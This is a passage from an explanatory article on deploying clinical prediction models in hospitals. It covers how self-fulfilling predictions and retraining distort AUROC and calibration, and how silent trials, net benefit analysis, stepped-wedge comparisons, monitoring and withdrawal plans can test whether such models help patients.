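| Deaths among 1,000 high-risk patients | 500 | 700 |
| Deaths among 1,000 low-risk patients | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 78% |
| Specificity | 62% | 73% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The new rule causes 200 extra deaths, yet the model appears to have become better at telling who will die. Calibration reveals a change, since the model predicted 700 deaths and 900 patients died. But if a hospital responds by recalibrating, the predicted risk for the untreated group will rise to 70%. The model then has perfect calibration and a higher AUROC than before, and seems to give an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

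Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether such a rule does harm depends on how much the treatment would have helped those patients, which the predicted risk doesn't measure.

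### When does a higher AUROC mean harm?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting, where a model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome and the hospital treats patients on one side of a threshold. They call the model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call the model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment rule than under the old one.

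Their result relies on these assumptions:

- Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it follows the threshold for every patient, and the threshold separates the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.
- Both groups include some patients with the outcome and some without it.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so only that group's outcomes can change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues gave the full proof in their 2023 preprint. With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If q is the share of patients at high risk, h is their risk of death and l is the risk of the others, then

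AUROC = ½ × [ qh / (qh + (1 − q)l) + (1 − q)(1 − l) / (q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − l)) ]

The first fraction is sensitivity and the second is specificity. Raising h or lowering l, with the other held fixed, increases both. The AUROC therefore rises whenever the two groups' risks move apart, whether because the high-risk patients got worse or the low-risk patients got better.

| Treated before | Treated now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
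|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Low-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |

If the treatment helps both low-risk and high-risk patients, a rule that treats only the low-risk group always raises the AUROC, and a rule that treats only the high-risk group always lowers it. The rule is harmful if it took treatment away from patients and beneficial if it extended treatment to them. The hospital already knows which it did, so the AUROC adds no information about whether the rule is harmful. The AUROC is more informative when the hospital isn't sure whether the treatment helps.

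The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy before deployment. Excellent external validation therefore gives no assurance that the new treatment rule is safe.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how an accurate model can harm patients, using the example of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment gives radiotherapy only to patients with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least. The gap in survival between patients with slow-growing tumours and those with fast-growing tumours then widens.

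They also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, with odds ratios between 0.4 and 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how often such models occur in hospitals, because the researchers chose the combinations themselves.

Before introducing a model, most hospitals treat some patients and not others, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave both cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a model may have harmed patients when a hospital has already deployed it without properly evaluating its effect on them.

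### A helpful model that looks worse

Now suppose the hospital had treated no one, and the two groups' risks without treatment were 50% and 20%. It then starts treating everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, and treatment halves their risk to 25%. Deaths fall from 700 to 450, but the model's AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.54 and its PPV from 50% to 25%. If treatment had lowered the risk to 15%, more patients would have survived, but the AUROC would have been 0.46, making the model look worse than guessing.

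Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could happen with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high predicted risk, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never drops. When the model is later evaluated, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Clinicians may then lose trust in a model that was preventing harm, and the hospital may switch it off.

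*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published health-record model. When the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated, the simulation changed the record to "treated" with a set probability. If that patient had suffered the adverse outcome, the simulation then removed the outcome with another set probability. The AUROC fell substantially as both probabilities approached 1, although the model had not changed. In another simulation, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, which distorted the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%.

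They also derived a correction. If the model affects treatment only through its alerts, then

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model reduced the overall death rate by 12.5 percentage points and flagged half the patients. The corrected PPV is 25% + 12.5% / 0.5 = 50%, which is the true figure. But the hospital must know how much the treatment helps. If it believed treatment lowered flagged patients' risk by 15 points instead of 25, it would calculate a corrected PPV of 40%. Estimating that effect from records would again be valid only if there were no unmeasured confounding, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge.

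A model's accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to its effect on care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes external changes, such as an ageing population, from changes the model causes, such as readmissions that staff prevent because of a high score. The two kinds of change can occur together.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low accuracy after deployment, such as Wong, Otles and colleagues found for the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, could partly reflect successful treatment. That is possible in principle, but it is probably not the main explanation for the Epic model's results, because version 1 also did worse than its successor when it ran silently and clinicians couldn't see its scores or act on them.

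### Calibrated before and after deployment

The second result of van Amsterdam and colleagues concerns calibration. For patients with features x,

change in risk = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on their risk)

In the first example, the share of high-risk patients who got treatment fell from 1 to 0, and treatment lowered their risk by 20 percentage points, so their risk rose by 1 × 20 = 20 points. A model that was correct before deployment can stay correct only if this product is zero for every kind of patient, which means that either the hospital treats them as it did before or the treatment it changed makes no difference to their outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

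If a hospital uses a model to prevent deaths and the model's predictions of death are still accurate a year later, the model has probably not prevented many, so stable calibration is not proof of success.

But the conclusion is too strong if a model can be "useful" without improving the outcome it predicts. Suppose radiotherapy doesn't affect the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours. A model that led doctors to stop using it for these patients would spare them the side effects, and its survival predictions would stay correct. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers wanted to send low-risk patients home without increasing deaths, so unchanged mortality would have been a success.

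The proof also depends on the simple setting, where the model has one yes-or-no feature and each predicted risk belongs to one kind of patient. In a model with more features, many kinds of patient can have a predicted risk of 30%. If a new treatment lowers the risk to 20% for half of them and raises it to 40% for the other half, the model still looks perfectly calibrated at 30%. Outside changes can also hide an effect, for example if patients arrive sicker in the same year that the model starts to save lives.

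### Retraining on altered data

When a model's accuracy drops, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent patients. In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that a prognostic model's success could undermine this retraining, because the recent data include the effects of the treatment that the old model prompted.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that identifies a drug as a risk factor for emergency admission. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer patients are admitted. If the developer then trains a new score on the old prescriptions and the new outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning that had kept patients safe.

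Liley and colleagues then analysed what happens when a developer does this repeatedly. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Suppose also that doctors give extra care whenever the predicted risk is above 30%.

1. The original model predicts 40%, so the patients get extra care and 20% have the outcome.
2. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the extra care stops and 40% have the outcome.
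3. The next model predicts 40%, and the cycle starts again.

Each model fits its training data perfectly, but its predictions are wrong as soon as it replaces the previous model. Half the time, patients don't receive care that would cut their risk by 50%.

If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle. Suppose the care prompted by a predicted risk of ρ reduces the true risk to 40% × (1 − ρ). Successive models then predict 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, eventually settling at about 28.6%. That prediction is accurate only because doctors respond to it as they do, so anyone who takes it for the risk without extra care will underestimate the danger. Liley and colleagues show that the predictions instead keep swinging between two values if, near the settling point, a rise in predicted risk lowers the true risk by at least the same amount.

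They assume that the developer uses only the latest round of data and that each model fits that data perfectly. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse performance in use, so a hospital may reject an improved model for the wrong reason.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked, and kept sensitivity at 90%. After a single retraining, the specificity of the mortality model fell by 9% to 39%. Models can also interfere with each other. When the researchers built the mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury was in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. They found no updating method that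 worked in every situation, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model.

Retraining can also make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for choosing who gets ECMO, the machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital requires at least 10%, so it stops giving such patients ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some such patients.

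One remedy is to withhold the score from a random group of patients and retrain the model on them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that the developer has to create this group deliberately. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, probably in part because doctors had reasons not to treat them. A holdout group can harm patients. In the example of the helpful model, withholding the score from a random tenth of the 1,000 high-risk patients would lead to about 25 extra deaths. Ansari and colleagues note that such a group becomes harder to justify once the model is part of standard care.

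Scotland's national risk score, SPARRA, shows how the problem arises in a deployed system. It estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland has calculated version 3 every month since 2012–13 for almost the whole population, and GPs can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* presents version 4, which Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use. If GPs used version 3 scores to prevent admissions, version 4 will underestimate the risk of the patients they helped.

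Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3, but this can't show whether such a bias exists, because the test records come from the same years as the training records. A model fitted to early data also kept its accuracy on dates up to 2017. That is reassuring about ordinary changes over time, but not about the bias, because GPs had access to version 3 throughout. Almost everyone had a score, so there was no obvious comparison group for estimating version 3's effect.

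### How common is this harm likely to be?

The evidence so far is not enough to estimate how often accurate models harm patients in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data, and the ECMO and radiotherapy cases are hypothetical. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review of models in clinical use, found that impact assessments consistently reported success. But many of the models had a high risk of bias and no plan for updating, and hospitals may be less likely to publish their failures.

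The risk probably depends heavily on what the model is for. Most alerts for sepsis or deterioration lead to more care for high-risk patients, and if that care works, it will tend to prevent the predicted outcome. Self-fulfilling harm is more likely where a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment, as can happen with scarce intensive care or burdensome cancer treatment. It may particularly affect groups who received worse care in the past, because a model will correctly predict worse outcomes for them and doctors may then take those predictions as a reason to withhold treatment. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology raised this concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*.

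The harm may be smaller in practice because clinicians often modify or ignore a model's recommendations. Yang and colleagues describe this as one of the gaps between prediction and outcome. If doctors in the first example withheld treatment from only 30% of the high-risk patients, chosen at random, there would be 60 extra deaths instead of 200.

This reply is partly right, but low adherence reduces the benefit of a good model just as much. It also makes harm harder to notice. With 60 extra deaths, the AUROC rises only from 0.66 to 0.69, which a hospital could easily attribute to chance. The number of extra deaths also depends heavily on which patients doctors follow the model for, as in the earlier example of overridden alerts. If doctors could recognise the 200 high-risk patients whom treatment would save, they could follow the model for the other 800 without any extra deaths.

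High agreement is also hard to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that it may mean clinicians are relying on the model appropriately or too much. Clinicians have less room to disagree when a hospital writes the threshold into its treatment protocol, which van Amsterdam and colleagues say is how many of these models enter care.

A hospital can test whether its model's predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a procedure that experiments on a fixed number of cases and returns a yes or no. The hospital could repeat it as practice changes, but a "yes" would not show whether the effect helped or harmed patients.

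## How should a hospital test a model before and after switching it on?

Treatment prompted by a model's predictions can distort how accurate the model appears, so a hospital should measure accuracy before anyone sees the predictions and arrange a comparison group for after the model is switched on. The checks below start with those that need the fewest resources.

| Step | Question | Reason to stop |
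|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Who will do what, for which patients? | Nobody can name an action |
| 2. Read the developer's evidence | Do the treatments, missing data and outcomes in the training data suit this decision? | The developer won't disclose the inputs or the outcome definition |
| 3. Compare data feeds | Does the model receive the kind of data it trained on? | An important input is absent, late or coded differently |
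| 4. Validate on local records | Would the model have been accurate here? | It ranks or calibrates poorly, overall or in a large group |
| 5. Run a silent trial | Does it work on live data? | It does clearly worse than in step 4 |
| 6. Set the threshold | Are the alerts worth their false alarms? | No workable threshold has a positive net benefit |
| 7. Introduce it in stages | Do patients do better than a comparison group? | Patients do worse, or staff don't respond |
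| 8. Monitor | Are inputs, alerts, treatment and outcomes still as expected? | A measure crosses a preset limit and nobody can explain why |
| 9. Withdraw | What will staff use instead? | No substitute is ready, so withdrawal has to wait |

### The decision, the evidence and the data feed

A hospital needs a plan specific enough to test, rather than a general goal such as "improve sepsis care". For example, when a score reaches the threshold, the nurse in charge examines the patient within 30 minutes and calls a doctor if she suspects infection. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends specifying who receives the output, when the model runs, what information is available by then, what action follows and how staff handle errors. If the plan is to withhold something from low-risk patients, such as a hospital bed, the hospital needs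 to estimate their risk without it, not just their risk under current care.

The developer should explain which treatments the training patients received, whether the inputs include orders or drugs, how the software handles missing data, and which patients were counted as not having the outcome. The developer may provide some of this only on request. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed version 2 of its sepsis model.

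Evidence that a model helps patients is rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. A hospital that required such evidence before buying would have almost no devices to choose from, so it needs to set up its own comparison group or join a study that has one.

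Engineers should check the data feed by comparing each important input's units, typical values, share missing and delay before reaching the model with those in the training data. Dutta and colleagues matched every input of the Epic model to a local equivalent. They treated an empty oxygen field as "room air" and left other gaps for the model to handle. This is sensible if nurses record oxygen only when they give it, but wrong for a patient who received oxygen that the nurse forgot to record.

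They also checked their data queries and sepsis definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. Such a check takes little effort and can find gross errors. But even if all 35 records match, the true error rate could be as high as 8%.

### How many patients does local validation need?

Local validation includes the stress tests for missing data and hidden variables, and its precision usually depends on the number of patients with the outcome. To estimate a sensitivity of s to within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

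patients with the outcome = s(1 − s) × (1.96 / margin)²

To estimate a sensitivity of 60% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, a hospital needs 92 sepsis cases. A margin of 5 points requires 369. If 4.1% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 2,250 or 9,000 patients in total. Estimating the overall ratio of observed to predicted outcomes requires a similar number of cases. With 100 cases, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% below the estimate to 21% above it. Estimating calibration slopes or performance in subgroups requires more cases.

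The hospital should check calibration within subgroups as well as overall, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, half of them over 70, and 100 patients have the outcome. The overall prediction matches the observed rate. If 75 of the 100 cases are among the older patients, however, the observed rate is 15% in that group and 5% in the younger one. The ratio of observed to predicted outcomes is then 1.5 in the older group (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 1.9) and 0.5 in the younger group (about 0.3 to 0.7). The hospital should repeat this check for patients whose important inputs are missing.

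Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated it as one, it differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average, although only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. A hospital can first use past patients to find the actual risk at each score, then check whether that risk is similar across groups.

A single alert threshold can also work very differently across groups. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for all patients. Among those under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% but falsely flagged 32%. Performance can vary by location too. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital could reasonably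 switch the alerts on only in the emergency department.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so an analyst can count each patient once or count every prediction. Suppose a woman develops sepsis 60 hours after admission, and the model raises alerts at hours 2, 20, 51 and 57. A man who never develops sepsis triggers five alerts. Counting each patient once gives one success and one false alarm, a PPV of 50%. If the analyst instead counts every alert, and treats one as correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, one of the nine alerts is correct and the PPV is 11%.

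Tuttle and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real data, with 6 false alarms per true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions. They also object that the patient count uses only the last eight hours before sepsis, which an analyst can identify only by knowing when sepsis began. The patient count therefore leaves out the woman's three early false alarms.

Muting repeat alerts can make matters worse. Many hospitals silence them for some hours, and in the example the alert at hour 51 would silence the useful one at hour 57. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC for predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis caused useful alerts to be muted.

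The hospital should count flagged patients if staff add a patient to a watchlist once per stay, and alerts if every alert interrupts a nurse. At Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues found about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. For each Michigan score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within four hours, 68 were not, although many of these were repeats for the same patient.

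### What a silent trial adds

Because a silent trial uses live data, it can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as a blood result that reaches the model an hour late. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) suggests checking data availability, delays, missing values, calibration, subgroups, and how often patients are of a kind the model can't handle. Nobody should change the model during the trial, because the results would then mix several versions.

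How long the trial must run depends on how many outcomes it needs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent run of a length-of-stay model at a children's hospital, with results for each month. The run covered 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. That may be enough for length of stay, which every patient has, but an outcome with an incidence of 4% would occur only about seven times a month.

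Replacing an existing model complicates a silent trial. The hospitals in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study relied on their sepsis alerts for patient care and could not silence the old and new versions at the same time. A silent trial of the new model then measures its accuracy while the old model still influences care.

A silent trial can't show whether staff will respond to the alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial also can't directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an early outcome that correlates with the outcome of interest. This shortens the wait, but the result is only as reliable as the correlation.

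Hospitals have little guidance on how to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found that methods and terminology vary widely and that no formal standard exists. The CANAIRI collaboration is writing one. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presented the collaboration as a way to support local evaluation. McCradden says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that the group would like silent trials to become mandatory.

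### Are the alerts worth their false alarms?

Net benefit puts true alerts and false alarms on one scale. The hospital first decides how many unnecessary checks it would accept to find one true case. If it would accept 19, it should check anyone with a risk of at least 5%, because one in 20 patients at that risk has the condition. This risk is the threshold probability, t, and each false alarm counts as t/(1 − t) of a true case:

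net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and n the number of patients.

In Wong, Currey and colleagues' analysis, 4.1% of the Michigan patients had sepsis. At the chosen alert setting, the model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83. For every 1,000 patients, that works out to about 25 true positives (1,000 × 0.041 × 0.60) and 163 false positives (1,000 × 0.959 × 0.17).

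| t | False alarms accepted per true case | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.0246 − 0.163 × 0.053 = 0.0160 | −0.0095 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0246 − 0.163 × 0.111 = 0.0065 | −0.0656 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 0.0246 − 0.163 × 0.176 = −0.0042 | −0.1282 |

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. A net benefit of 0.016 is equivalent to finding 16 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The alerts produce 6.6 false alarms per true case, so they are worthwhile for a hospital that would accept nine per true case but not for one that would accept only 5.7. They break even when t is 13%, which equals the PPV. When t is below about 2%, checking everyone would be better than using the model.

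In this table, t reflects how the hospital values false alarms, and the alert setting stays at a score of 14. To choose a setting, the hospital fixes t and compares the net benefit of several settings. In the first section's invented table of 1,000 patients, flagging everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more gives 90 true and 210 false positives, while flagging only those at 50% or more gives 50 true and 50 false positives. The lower setting has the higher net benefit if t is 10% (0.067 against 0.044), but the higher setting is better if t is 30% (0.029 against zero).

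The net benefit formula counts an alert as a success even if a doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. A hospital should therefore calculate net benefit using only scores produced before the first relevant order. It should also count patients for whom the model has no usable score. At Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all cases.

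Net benefit also doesn't account for how much work staff can do. Michigan had 32,642 encounters over four months, or about 270 a day. The model would flag about 50 of these patients, seven of them with sepsis. If each check takes ten minutes, that is more than eight hours of nursing time a day. Too many false alarms may also make staff slower to respond to true ones, and *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) cites hospital studies that found this association. One option is to set a limit on alerts first, as Jang, Choi and colleagues do in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026). Several of them work for a company that sells such software. If the model misses most cases even at the highest alert rate staff can handle, the hospital needs more staff or a different model.

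### Choosing a comparison group

Once the alerts go live, comparing the patients staff acted on with those they didn't is one of the worst ways to test the model, though it is the easiest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward admissions with high-risk alerts. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient who had an arrest two hours after the alert, before staff could respond, would count in the second group. The percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 arrests, so eight such patients would explain half the difference. Staff may also have had reasons not to intervene for some patients, such as a decision not to resuscitate.

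A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by introducing the alerts ward by ward in random order. Wards still waiting for the alerts serve as the comparison, and the analysis adjusts for changes over time. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports the SCREEN trial, which used this design on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and turned on alerts in five wards every two months. The software ran silently on each ward beforehand, so researchers could compare patients flagged before the alerts became visible with patients flagged afterward.

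Hospitals can use the same approach without randomising. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews a programme introduced in stages at 19 American hospitals, in which specially trained nurses checked risk scores remotely and called the local rapid response team. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 30-day mortality was 16% lower at hospitals where the programme was running than at those still waiting for it. This is better evidence than comparing patients by whether staff responded to their alerts, but the hospitals that started first may also have been better staffed.

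A single hospital with a fixed threshold can also use regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design for Epic's deterioration score. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the method fails if another rule, such as automatic review by a senior doctor, starts at the same score.

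### What have outcome trials found?

A recent cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' documentation, had encouraging results across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients on units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stays were about 4% shorter, after a correction to the published figure, and that unexpected transfers to intensive care became more common. Those transfers may have been one way the system saved lives, so a hospital that judged its alerts by whether such transfers fell could wrongly conclude that the alerts had failed.

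The CoMET trial found no benefit from showing staff how each patient's predicted risk was changing. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested displays of this risk based on continuous heart and breathing data. Only some beds had the display, and clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of those beds. Keim-Malpass and colleagues excluded these patients from the analysis, and report that clinicians tended to move sicker patients into beds with the display. These moves make the trial weak evidence that the model is useless, and are a good reason to randomise whole wards. The trial does suggest, however, that a display and some training are not enough by themselves.

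A simple rule is sometimes enough. The SCREEN trial tested alerts based on qSOFA, which uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, in 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was significantly lower with the alerts than without screening, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). The trial did not compare the rule with a machine-learning model.

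Taj and colleagues report two Taiwanese trials of models that read ECGs. In one, with 15,965 patients, doctors received a warning when the ECG suggested a high risk of death, and 90-day mortality was 3.6%, compared with 4.3% under usual care. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs. A working alert should produce this pattern, since the warnings were about those patients, though Taj and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution. The other trial, published in 2025 with 13,631 patients, increased new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.1% to 1.5% but did not change 30-day mortality. Its researchers had also changed the definition of their main outcome, which makes the increase less convincing.

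Care processes usually improved in the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed. In one trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. But three of the four studies that reported lower mortality were not randomised.

Yin and colleagues pooled trials outside intensive care and found that, for alerts from predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), which is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. Their main analysis leaves out CONCERN because it included intensive care units, and SCREEN because it counted deaths up to 90 days. The pooled result is therefore more pessimistic than the full set of trials, but hospitals still can't assume that a model that predicts well will save lives. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction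 System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger stepped-wedge trial planned at several Korean hospitals.

### A monitoring plan

The silent trial provides the baseline for monitoring. Input problems appear within days and outcome problems only after months, so the plan needs both.

| What to track | How often | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: units, typical values, delays | Daily | A sudden shift, or results that arrive late |
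| Missing-data rates, by input and ward | Weekly | A rate outside its usual range |
| Alerts, by ward, patient group and missing inputs | Weekly | Alerts double, or almost stop in one group |
| Treatment: response times, antibiotics, overrides | Monthly | Staff ignore most alerts, or unflagged patients wait longer for care |
| Outcomes: deaths, missed cases, calibration | Quarterly | Results worse than in the comparison group |

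A hospital can use simple statistics to estimate the usual range of a missing-data rate. If a blood count is missing for 30% of 1,000 patients in a typical week, chance alone will rarely move the rate outside 26% to 34%. A new rule that every patient gets a lactate test would show up in the missing-data rates in the first week, long before the hospital had enough deaths to detect poor calibration. Dutta and colleagues calculated AUROC for each week of their silent trial and found no drift, but a smaller hospital would have too few cases for weekly figures.

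The hospital should plan to track treatment, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model has become less accurate or its alerts are preventing more cases. It should also track unflagged patients, since staff may become less watchful when no alert appears.

Changing a model can seriously alter which patients it flags, even when the total number of alerts stays the same. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared two ways of adding laboratory results to an existing model, updating it and retraining it. Both resulting models flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the retrained model caught 18.8% and the updated model only 4.2%. In a typical test set with 889 such patients, the retrained model caught 167 and the updated model 38. Using separate thresholds for patients with and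 without laboratory results raised the updated model's catch rate in this group to 20.3%. A hospital should therefore treat any update as a new model and repeat the local validation and a short silent run.

### Withholding some alerts at random

The hospital can hide a random share of the alerts to learn what happens without them, which monitoring can't show. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* describes a study of 571 patients in St. Louis in which the software either sent alerts to the rapid response team or hid them. Almost the same share of patients went to intensive care with alerts (17.8%) as without (18.2%).

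The ethical difficulty of hiding alerts depends on what the hospital wants to learn. Suppose it flags 50 patients a day, and the alerts reduce their risk of death from 10% to 9%. Hiding a tenth of the alerts for a year would affect about 1,800 patients and cause about 18 extra deaths. Even then, the hospital would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference in mortality. Measuring the model's accuracy takes far fewer patients. Hiding 400 alerts is enough to estimate a PPV of 13% to within about 3 percentage points, and would cause four extra deaths on the same assumptions.

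If the alerts do harm, for example by drawing nurses away from other patients, hiding them saves lives. Nobody knows before a trial whether the alerts help or harm, and Yin and colleagues' wide interval suggests that this uncertainty is real. The best time to randomise is therefore at the start. A hospital that can train only half its wards at first can choose them at random, and nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had. Hiding the alerts is more dangerous later, when staff rely on them and may have given up older checks.

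An ethics committee should approve any such plan, and usual care must continue for patients whose alerts are hidden. The hospital could choose to always show alerts for patients with the highest scores, but then it would not learn whether alerts help the patients for whom they may matter most.

### Switching the model off

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals adapt or retire models. A hospital should name one person who can switch the model off at once. It should set the limits for doing so before the launch, when nobody has an interest in defending the results. If a data feed breaks, the alerts should stop the same day, but a slow decline in accuracy leaves time to investigate.

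Staff may have stopped doing routine sepsis checks because they expect an alert, so the hospital should restart those checks before it withdraws the model. Withdrawing the model ward by ward in random order also lets the hospital compare care with and without the alerts again.

### What a small hospital can drop or share

The two critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals) in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases of sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, one such hospital needs ten months to estimate a model's sensitivity to within 10 points, and more than three years to estimate it to within 5. A trial needs about 6,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 8%, and one such hospital would take nearly 60 years to see that many.

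A small hospital can therefore drop its own mortality trial, weekly accuracy figures and detailed subgroup results, and rely on larger studies instead. It can share the validation and the silent trial with similar hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed each site separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data left a hospital. Eight small hospitals that contribute 46 cases each have enough for the 5-point margin. They could also introduce the model at different times, as did the smaller Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026).

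Each hospital still has to check its own data feed, missing-data rates and number of alerts, because a pooled result can look good even if one member's laboratory results never reach the model. A hospital with nine sepsis cases a month can also have staff read each of those patients' charts to see whether the model sent an alert, whether the alert came before the doctor acted, and how anyone responded to it. A hospital that can't manage these checks would do better with a simple bedside rule such as qSOFA, which nurses can calculate without a data feed.

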